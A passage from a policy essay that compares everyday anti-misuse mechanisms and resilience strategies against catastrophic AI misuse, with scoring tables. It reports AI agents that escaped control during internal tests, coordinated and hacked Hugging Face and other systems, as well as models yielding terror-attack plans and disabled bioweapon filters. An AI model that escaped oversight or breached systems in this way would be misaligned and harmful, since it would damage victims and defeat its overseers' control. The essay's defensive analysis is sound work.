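But AI is now cheap and easy to adapt. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews with former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using AI for combat and daily operations. Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, cites a test by the US Government Accountability Office, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the power grid. A plan is only one step in an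 attack, and the investigators didn't try to carry any out, but the test shows that safeguards on several leading models did not reliably prevent that step.

Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Bombings require fewer unusual skills, so they are more likely, and companies would be wrong to neglect them. But a country can survive and learn from most bombings, however terrible. It might not be able to do the same with a pandemic, because a pathogen, unlike a bomb, can copy itself.

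### NotPetya

Some computer attacks copy themselves. In June 2017, Russian military hackers planted destructive code in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The code, later named NotPetya, looked like ransomware, but paying didn't restore a victim's files. It spread from computer to computer without further instructions. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, and it also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it enter computers that had the fix.

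NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine, but it spread abroad through the networks of international companies with offices there. It disabled the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and part of the delivery company FedEx. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, ten times the pre-mortem's threshold for a major event.

Few everyday mechanisms could have stopped the 2017 NotPetya attack. The code bypassed spam filters because it arrived through a real supplier's update. The threat of punishment did little to deter a foreign military. The US charged six Russian officers in 2020, but none has stood trial. Installing Microsoft's fix sooner would have slowed the spread, and stricter limits on which computers could connect to each other would have contained more of it.

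Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly by luck. It had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. NotPetya destroyed all but one copy of the system that controlled access to Maersk's network. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack. An offline backup would have given the company the same protection without relying on luck.

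NotPetya was not a catastrophe in the sense used here, because businesses rebuilt their systems and learned from the attack. But it shows that an attack doesn't always need more steps to reach more victims. The hackers compromised one supplier, and the code spread from there on its own. AI can now do some of the hackers' work too, as Anthropic found in the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025. If AI makes self-spreading code easier to write, people with less skill than the Russian military may release it, and they may be even worse at controlling where it goes.

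### Does fighting fraud prepare anyone for a catastrophe?

Everyday abuse gives companies a reason to fund people, data and tools that could also help prevent a catastrophe. At Anthropic, for example, the team that pursues scammers also handles biological misuse. The company's 2026 report included five biological cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system.

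A team that already bans fraudsters knows how to link accounts, preserve evidence and contact the authorities. But to recognise the danger in a grant application, the team also needs to know virology, which investigating scams doesn't teach.

Everyday defences help more against a catastrophic attack when it shares more steps with ordinary crime. Both a ransomware gang and a saboteur have to break into a network, so requiring a second proof of identity at login hinders both. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps, and everyday security reduces it to 80% at four of them. The chance of completing all ten falls from 60% to 30%, through measures that a company would want anyway. A biological attack shares fewer steps with ordinary crime, so everyday defences help less against it.

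Success against everyday abuse can also make people feel safer than they are. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". Someone who has seen a filter stop millions of scams may assume it would also stop a terrorist, though it may never have been tested against one.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence of safety. Years without a catastrophe are evidence of safety, but very weak evidence. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is still a 60% chance of ten years without one. It would take about 300 such years to be 95% sure that the yearly chance was below 1%, and that assumes the chance stayed the same throughout, even though AI models change every few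 months.

Safeguards can also be missing without anyone noticing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and downgraded a verdict it had published in February. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users, but the filters' leak rate in tests doesn't apply to conversations where they were off. Angry customers would have exposed a similar gap in protection against everyday fraud within days.

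The spillover argument is a good reason to pay for everyday security, especially against cyberattacks, but it doesn't justify using fraud or spam statistics to measure how well society is protected from a pandemic. Defenders need separate tests of that protection. Carpenter and colleagues propose systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios, so that analysts at least consider dangers with no precedent. Analysts can't imagine every danger, but a scenario can reveal that a plan depends on a laboratory or backup that doesn't exist.

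### Before, during and after the harm

Many everyday mechanisms take effect after the harm, when people use what they learned from one incident to prevent the next. This helps much less when the first incident is a catastrophe, so it matters when each mechanism takes effect.

| When it acts | Mechanism | Use against everyday misuse | Use against a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Liability and insurance premiums | Make carelessness expensive | Weaker once losses exceed what a firm or insurer can pay |
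| Before | Community norms | Discourage members from taking risks | Little effect on outsiders, unless suppliers or laws enforce them |
| Before | Supplier checks | Refuse suspicious customers | Strong if every attacker needs the supplier |
| Before and during | Authentication and blocklists | Keep out impostors and known offenders | Help only if the attack requires access to a protected system |
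| During | Anti-abuse teams | Stop a campaign after the first reports | Help if there are visible preparations or the attack is slow |
| During | Divided networks, or isolation of infected people | Confine each incident | Limit how far the harm spreads |
| After | Refunds, damages and insurance payments | Compensate victims | Too small, and money can't restore lives |
| After | Backups and emergency care | Shorten disruption | Help survivors recover, if the supplies survive too |

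Liability appears twice because the threat of damages can deter harm beforehand, and the payment compensates for it afterwards. Companies believe the threat for everyday misuse because damages are paid regularly. For liability to prevent an AI catastrophe, they would have to act on the threat even though no court has ever awarded damages for one.

Anti-abuse teams have a similar difficulty. A bank can learn of a new scam from the first few victims' complaints and block later attempts. A team trying to stop a biological attack has to act on preparations alone, and most of the people who look suspicious will be legitimate scientists. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask an AI model about a dangerous virus is planning an attack. Even a monitor that catches every attacker and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would flag about 100 innocent people for each attacker. That may be acceptable if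 flagged users only face a careful human review, but not if they are arrested.

Mechanisms that limit the spread of harm work even when nobody has identified the attacker. Doctors can isolate a patient without knowing whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory. They can turn some would-be catastrophes into smaller disasters. If an outbreak infects 200 people before doctors contain it, the attack has succeeded but society can absorb the loss. The relevant leak rate is therefore the share of attempts that get past both prevention and containment.

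### Small harms that add up

Nuisance-level misuse can become intolerable without any single large incident. Its total cost is:

total harm = number of attempts × leak rate × average loss

If scammers make a billion attempts a year, safeguards stop 99.9% of them, and each successful scam takes $200 on average, victims lose $200 million a year. If AI multiplies the attempts by 100 and safeguards still stop 99.9%, victims lose $20 billion, twice NotPetya's estimated damage. Defenders who report only the percentage stopped would miss the increase in losses.

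Attackers also use up things that society can't quickly replace, such as trust and volunteers' time. Thousands of worthless reports to curl's bug bounty and bots on Digg did serious damage, though no single one could have shut either down. If people stop believing phone calls, reviews and messages from strangers, honest users lose useful services. Each company sees only its own part of the loss, so it may be nobody's job to notice the total.

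Terrorism may change in the same gradual way. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", as extremists use ordinary software to make propaganda and find recruits. One better video or translation rarely matters much, but over several years many of them could increase the number of people willing to attempt an attack, which is *N* in the first formula.

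The mechanisms that contain everyday misuse are well suited to these harms because each incident still provides data that can be used to improve them. They just have to keep improving as the number of attempts grows.

### When nobody is attacking

An AI system can also do damage that no person intended. The hacking by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 was one of several such cases. Pazzanese reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government systems that year. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

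None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they led Anthropic to change its assessment. In September it described the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low".

Several everyday mechanisms have no obvious target when an AI agent escapes human control. The agent has no licence to revoke, and community norms and threats of punishment can influence only the people who build and run it. Liability works better because a court can at least identify the company whose agent escaped, though someone who loses control of a downloaded model may be harder to find.

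The number of attempts can also rise very quickly, because a program can run many copies of itself without recruiting anyone. If all the copies share a flaw, they may misbehave at the same time. The developer can stop them all at once while they run on its own computers. Once copies run on computers that other people control, there may be no way to stop them all together, and each victim has to rely on its own defences.

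Divided networks and offline backups still help, because they work whatever the intruder's motive. But an AI agent that works continuously can try more passwords and look for more openings than a human intruder, so companies would have much less time to shut it out.

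## Which mechanisms should a resilience strategy put first?

No government can strengthen every safeguard at once. It should start with compulsory DNA screening, offline backups and divided networks, because these reduce some of the worst harms regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. Next, it should give defenders early access to strong models, provided they have the staff to fix the flaws they find. Restricting AI models can give a country months more to do this work, though how much that time helps depends partly on which safeguards the country relies on.

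### Six criteria

A safeguard achieves little once the conditions it depends on are gone, however cheap it is. Asking new users for a phone number costs a website almost nothing, but it doesn't keep out someone who can buy a verification for ten cents. A government should therefore first check how far each safeguard's conditions still hold.

A mechanism's effect on the worst outcomes matters because one disaster could outweigh years of everyday losses. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. If misuse of AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that costly, the expected loss would be $16 billion a year. A safeguard that halved that chance would be worth $8 billion a year to the United States alone.

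The time it takes to build a safeguard matters more for AI than for cars or electricity. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so a safeguard that takes five years to build leaves people exposed to several generations of models.

A resilience strategy should consider cost and neglect together, because both affect how much protection the next pound buys. British banks already spend heavily on card fraud, so another million pounds would probably change little there, but it could give many small hospitals their first offline backup. Some neglect has a predictable cause. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) repeats an argument from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that each organisation invests too little in resilience because the benefits are spread so widely. For example, a DNA supplier that screens its orders pays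 the whole cost but receives a tiny share of the protection.

Defenders rarely know who will attack or with which model, so a safeguard that works against any attacker, whatever model they use, is worth more than one that works only against one company's customers. An effective safeguard can still be a bad choice because of its side effects. A passport check on every website would stop many fake accounts, but it would also end anonymity, exclude people without passports and give great power to whoever issues them.

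### Resilience or restriction?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, put resilience first in a June 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue mainly that restriction relies on a single chokepoint. Enriched uranium is a good chokepoint for nuclear weapons, but keeping those weapons scarce has still taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The techniques for building AI are public, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and decide who may use closed ones.

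Kapoor and Narayanan expect such powers to grow with each new model. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a bottleneck that gets too little attention in the argument. Simons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that governments can detect, count and withhold these chips. Chip controls can slow the development of new models, but they do nothing about copies of existing ones.

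Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated bug-finding as a precedent for managing a dangerous technology without restricting it. Fuzzers feed software vast numbers of odd inputs and record which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution works out which inputs would reach each part of a program. Both have found flaws for years at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download the tools. Defenders gained more than attackers because they could run the tools on their own code and the security industry paid for much of the work.

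This is good evidence that free access to a flaw-finding tool can help defenders. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, since a fuzzer reports a crash but doesn't steal a password and work its way through a network. The precedent also applies poorly to biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and someone has to inject it into each person. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on obstructing the later steps, for example by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

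They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI's effect on jobs is slow but is much more worried about its dangers. By their account, Thompson considers AI abnormal because it develops capabilities its makers did not foresee, and thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous. They object that his essay never specifies the rules.

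Thompson's point applies most to safeguards built for one known attack. DNA screening would be useless against a danger nobody had imagined, whereas a company could withhold a model that behaved alarmingly even before anyone understood why. The point applies less to backups and spare supplies, because they help with many kinds of disaster.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the leading developers but opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

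Unlike keeping finished models scarce, pacing also delays capabilities that defenders have never seen. It could reduce the danger from agents that escape during a company's own tests, before there are any users to restrict. But it would have to bind foreign developers too, or they would use the delay to catch up. Amodei also runs a company that could afford compliance more easily than a small competitor could.

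The policy researcher Helen Toner takes a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A dangerous capability tends to appear first in a few expensive models and to become cheap and common later. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". Governments can't make it last forever, but they can foresee the capability's spread and prepare for it.

A simple calculation shows why delay and preparation need each other:

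flaws left when attackers catch up = flaws at the start − (flaws fixed per month × months of delay)

Suppose a water company's systems have 100 serious flaws and its staff fix five a month. After a six-month delay, 70 flaws remain. Doubling either the delay or the rate of repair would leave 40, and doubling both would leave none. If the staff fix nothing, a delay of any length brings no lasting benefit.

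Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would change which technologies people have when the delay ends. *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues for speeding up inventions that favour defence over attack, especially those that need no central authority. Cleaner indoor air, for instance, hinders any airborne germ without anyone having to identify the attacker or watch the public. He uses Switzerland as an analogy because its mountains made it easier to defend and helped its people keep their freedom.

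Many defensive tools, such as flaw-finding AI, also help attackers, and installing new ventilation in millions of buildings would take many years. Besides defensive measures, Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) suggests giving the world the ability to cut available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and they raise little objection to testing models before release if it gives defenders more time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the "most neglected" defence and want to make it central, but they also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

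The remaining dispute is largely about how well governments work. A president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies, but resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of coordination and argue that it must improve. If it doesn't improve within the next year or two, relying on resilience may achieve very little, and even a clumsy restriction could do more good in the meantime.

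### A head start for defenders

Early access combines restriction with resilience, because a company withholds a capability from the public while defenders use it to find and fix their weaknesses. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. About 2,000 approved organisations and teams were using Daybreak by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan of April 2026 requires stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful capabilities.

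The programme's models are still improving. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced one that finds exploitable flaws, develops fixes and is trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. The company has tried the same approach in biology. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how it offers a specialised biology model to vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness.

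In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, gives a small example of what defenders can do with a model that is already public. Brockman asked it to check a personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including the absence of settings that stop forgers from sending email in Brockman's name, and it fixed them over the next hour. Many of the problems were probably harmless on their own.

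The example comes from someone who sells the product, and a personal website is an easy case. Nobody is harmed if it goes offline for an hour, but a water company can't let an AI system change a pumping station's controls without careful tests. Brockman acknowledges part of the difficulty. He writes that the aim should be to shorten the path from discovery to repair, and that just producing more findings for people to check would defeat the purpose. Curl's maintainers, for example, already have a backlog of genuine reports.

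Early access also gives defenders a head start of only months, and it lets a company decide who counts as a defender. In September 2026 OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose cyber response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents the year before. A private company made that choice in the middle of a war, and although many people would approve of it, the same company could refuse another government or withdraw its help later. Published rules for admission and a right of appeal would reduce this problem. So would competition, because a hospital that one company rejects could apply to another.

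### What the money buys

In the largest recent commitment, OpenAI promised $1 billion in September 2026 to help organisations with small security budgets, such as water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and the maintainers of free software. OpenAI wants them to use it within six months. The commitment consists of subsidised access to its models, training, technical support and partnerships, so a utility can't spend it on whatever it needs most, as it could with a grant.

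Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that more services and training won't solve decades-old security problems. Many utilities also need more workers who understand both computers and the physical equipment. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If the whole $1 billion were split equally among them, each would get $20,000 of help. That might be enough to find many flaws, but not to employ an engineer to fix them. OpenAI has partly recognised this need by starting a pilot that gives public bodies and water systems hands-on assistance as well as access.

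Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is separate from this programme and also covers research on diseases, over an unspecified number of years. The foundation was then finalising just over $130 million in resilience grants, equal to about 0.5% of the pledge.

Those grants cover biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Making a model safer isn't adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense. The biology grants fit the criteria best. They favour measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which few companies have a commercial reason to pay for. The UK AI Security Institute's resilience grants are much smaller, at up to £4 million in total.

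One objection to all such programmes, from Simons and colleagues, is that talk of resilience can make AI's advance seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people who must adjust to it. The objection applies with some force to OpenAI, whose own agents broke into Hugging Face and which now offers to help others prepare for similar attacks. But OpenAI does not ask only others to adjust. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, it calls on governments to require developers, the companies that host models, and the businesses that use them to secure the systems they control. It also asks for stronger public institutions and names old problems that better models alone won't fix, such as weak access controls and too little money for maintenance and recovery. In August, more than 150 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had already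 joined OpenAI's general appeal, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

Estonia's plan is more useful for setting priorities because it puts its measures in order. The country has lived with large cyberattacks since 2007. Raieste and colleagues advise a state to first choose the few functions whose loss would endanger life, money, public order or government itself, and rehearse running each without its usual computers. Next, they advise securing the digital services that everything else depends on, then setting minimum security standards and giving a regulator the power to suspend an unsafe service.

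The remaining steps are to let defenders act within hours, to train reservists, students and ordinary citizens, and to tell the public quickly about attacks. The state would grant defenders the legal authority to act beforehand and review its use afterwards. Raieste and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed and aim to stop them from paralysing the country. Some of the coauthors work for a technology company that could win work from such a plan, but the plan's first step costs little and a small country can begin it at once.

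Defensive AI can also create new weaknesses. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that power, transport and water companies are building AI into their core operations before they know how to contain its failures. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. A model's mistake at a water company might cut off the supply, which is more serious than a needless fraud alert from a bank. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be on hand to take over when it fails.

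Carnegie recommends building in safeguards now, before they become too expensive to add. Safeguards also matter for early access, because if thousands of utilities defend themselves with one company's model, a flaw or outage in it could weaken them all at once. A utility should therefore keep the staff and manual controls it would need to run without AI, even if the AI usually does the job better.

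### Measuring whether a country is ready

A government that wants to spend where it is weakest can use the method in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which sorts evidence about a country under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poor public health or heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers whatever helps during and just after a shock, including emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as DNA screening and the training of security specialists.

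An assessor then chooses measurable indicators for each heading. For cyberattacks, they could count past incidents, check how quickly organisations install security fixes, and use the number of users on the programming site GitHub as a rough guide to the supply of skilled staff. The results could also inform a developer's release decisions, since the same model is more dangerous in a country that doesn't screen DNA orders.

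Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia and found several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and better security in government departments. But they could not say whether Australia was ready, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough and they had no other countries' results to compare with. They also found no cybersecurity index that published its components in useful detail.

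They did not calculate an overall score, and a government that copies the method should be wary of doing so. A country that scores 9 out of 10 for hospitals, 9 for stockpiles and 0 for DNA screening averages a respectable 6, yet anyone can order a dangerous sequence there.

Countries can also score well on indicators and then perform badly. Gandhi and colleagues took some of their biological data from the Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the country had one of the higher death rates among rich nations. Practical tests are harder to pass without working safeguards. Inspectors could try to buy a disguised DNA sequence from every supplier, or time how long a hospital takes to restore its records from a backup. These tests would cover only a few safeguards, but they would show whether each of those works.

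Simons and colleagues apply the framework to companies that provide AI agents. They ask, for example, whether customers can detect a failure, stop an agent and recover, and whether a product is making society depend on something that may break. Their trial used Microsoft's public documents. This is a reasonable start, but relying on what companies publish may reward them for how well they document their practices rather than how good those practices are.

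### Three situations compared

The criteria give different answers in different circumstances. The tables below compare ten mechanisms in three situations:

- **Company services:** the strongest models stay on their developers' servers.
- **Open-weight copies:** anyone can download an equivalent model within months, which is close to the position in late 2026.
- **No operator:** AI agents act without a person directing them, and some run on computers that their developers don't control.

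Each score runs from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). For cost and neglect, 3 means that a little more money would achieve a lot, and for side effects, 3 means that there are few. The scores are judgements, and a well-informed reader could move many of them by a point. They combine as follows:

total = conditions × effect on the worst outcomes × (speed + cost and neglect + side effects)

The formula multiplies by the first two because speed and low cost can't make up for a safeguard that doesn't work. The table has no separate column for whether a mechanism is useful regardless of the model or actor, because a mechanism with this quality keeps the same total in all three situations.

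| Mechanism | Conditions (services, copies, no operator) | Worst outcomes | Speed | Cost and neglect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Offline backups and divided networks | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Early access for defenders | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Anti-abuse teams at AI companies | 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Norms among AI developers | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
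| Authentication | 3, 3, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bank fraud teams and refund rules | 3, 3, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Liability for AI developers | 2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Insurance for AI developers | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reputation systems and blocklists | 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These scores produce the following totals, out of a possible 81:

| Mechanism | Company services | Open-weight copies | No operator |
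|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Offline backups and divided networks | 42 | 42 | 28 |
| Early access for defenders | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Anti-abuse teams at AI companies | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Norms among AI developers | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Authentication | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Bank fraud teams and refund rules | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Liability for AI developers | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Insurance for AI developers | 8 | 4 | 4 |
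| Reputation systems and blocklists | 8 | 8 | 4 |

DNA screening and backups rank highest in every situation. A DNA supplier examines the same sequence whether a scientist, a terrorist or an AI agent orders it. Screening's high score assumes a law that covers all suppliers and requires regular testing, because the voluntary checks of 2023 failed badly. Backups are somewhat less useful against AI agents, which can search for gaps continuously.

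AI companies' anti-abuse teams lose the most value, falling from fourth place to seventh once criminals can download an equivalent model. Authentication rises from sixth to fourth because it works equally well wherever the model runs.

Giving defenders early access to models works poorly when an agent acts without a human operator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's internal tests with reduced safeguards, so a dangerous agent may exist before any outside defender has a comparable model. Developer liability works better in this situation than it does for open-weight copies, because a court can often identify the company whose agent escaped, and no criminal customer shares the blame.

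The tables leave out restriction because it changes the conditions under which the other mechanisms work. Keeping strong models behind company services triples the total for anti-abuse teams at AI companies, doubles it for developers' norms and raises it by half for early access, but adds nothing to the totals for DNA screening or backups. A country that depends on developers' safeguards therefore has more to gain from restriction than one that already screens DNA orders and can restore its hospitals' records. This supports Toner's view of delay as a way to prepare, and it gives governments a reason to judge any restriction by how much preparation they complete while it lasts.

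DNA screening stays first however speed, cost and side effects are weighted, but a different goal can change the ranking. If a government cares mainly about everyday losses, authentication and bank fraud teams should score 3 for effect, backups 2 and DNA screening 1. With open-weight copies in circulation, authentication then leads with 54, followed by bank fraud teams with 45 and backups with 42, while DNA screening falls to 21.

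The order also depends on which catastrophe seems most likely. Someone who expects a catastrophe from hacking would again give DNA screening a 1 for effect, and backups would rank first in all three situations. Since nobody can rule out either a hacking catastrophe or a biological attack, and each safeguard protects against a different one, a government should pay for both.

Urgency matters most while strong models are available only through company services. During that period, someone who gives speed more than twice the weight of side effects would put early access ahead of backups. That is defensible in a year when attackers are about to catch up, but it means accepting that a few AI companies will decide who gets help. Once open-weight copies are available, early access does not rank ahead of backups under any weighting of speed, cost and side effects.
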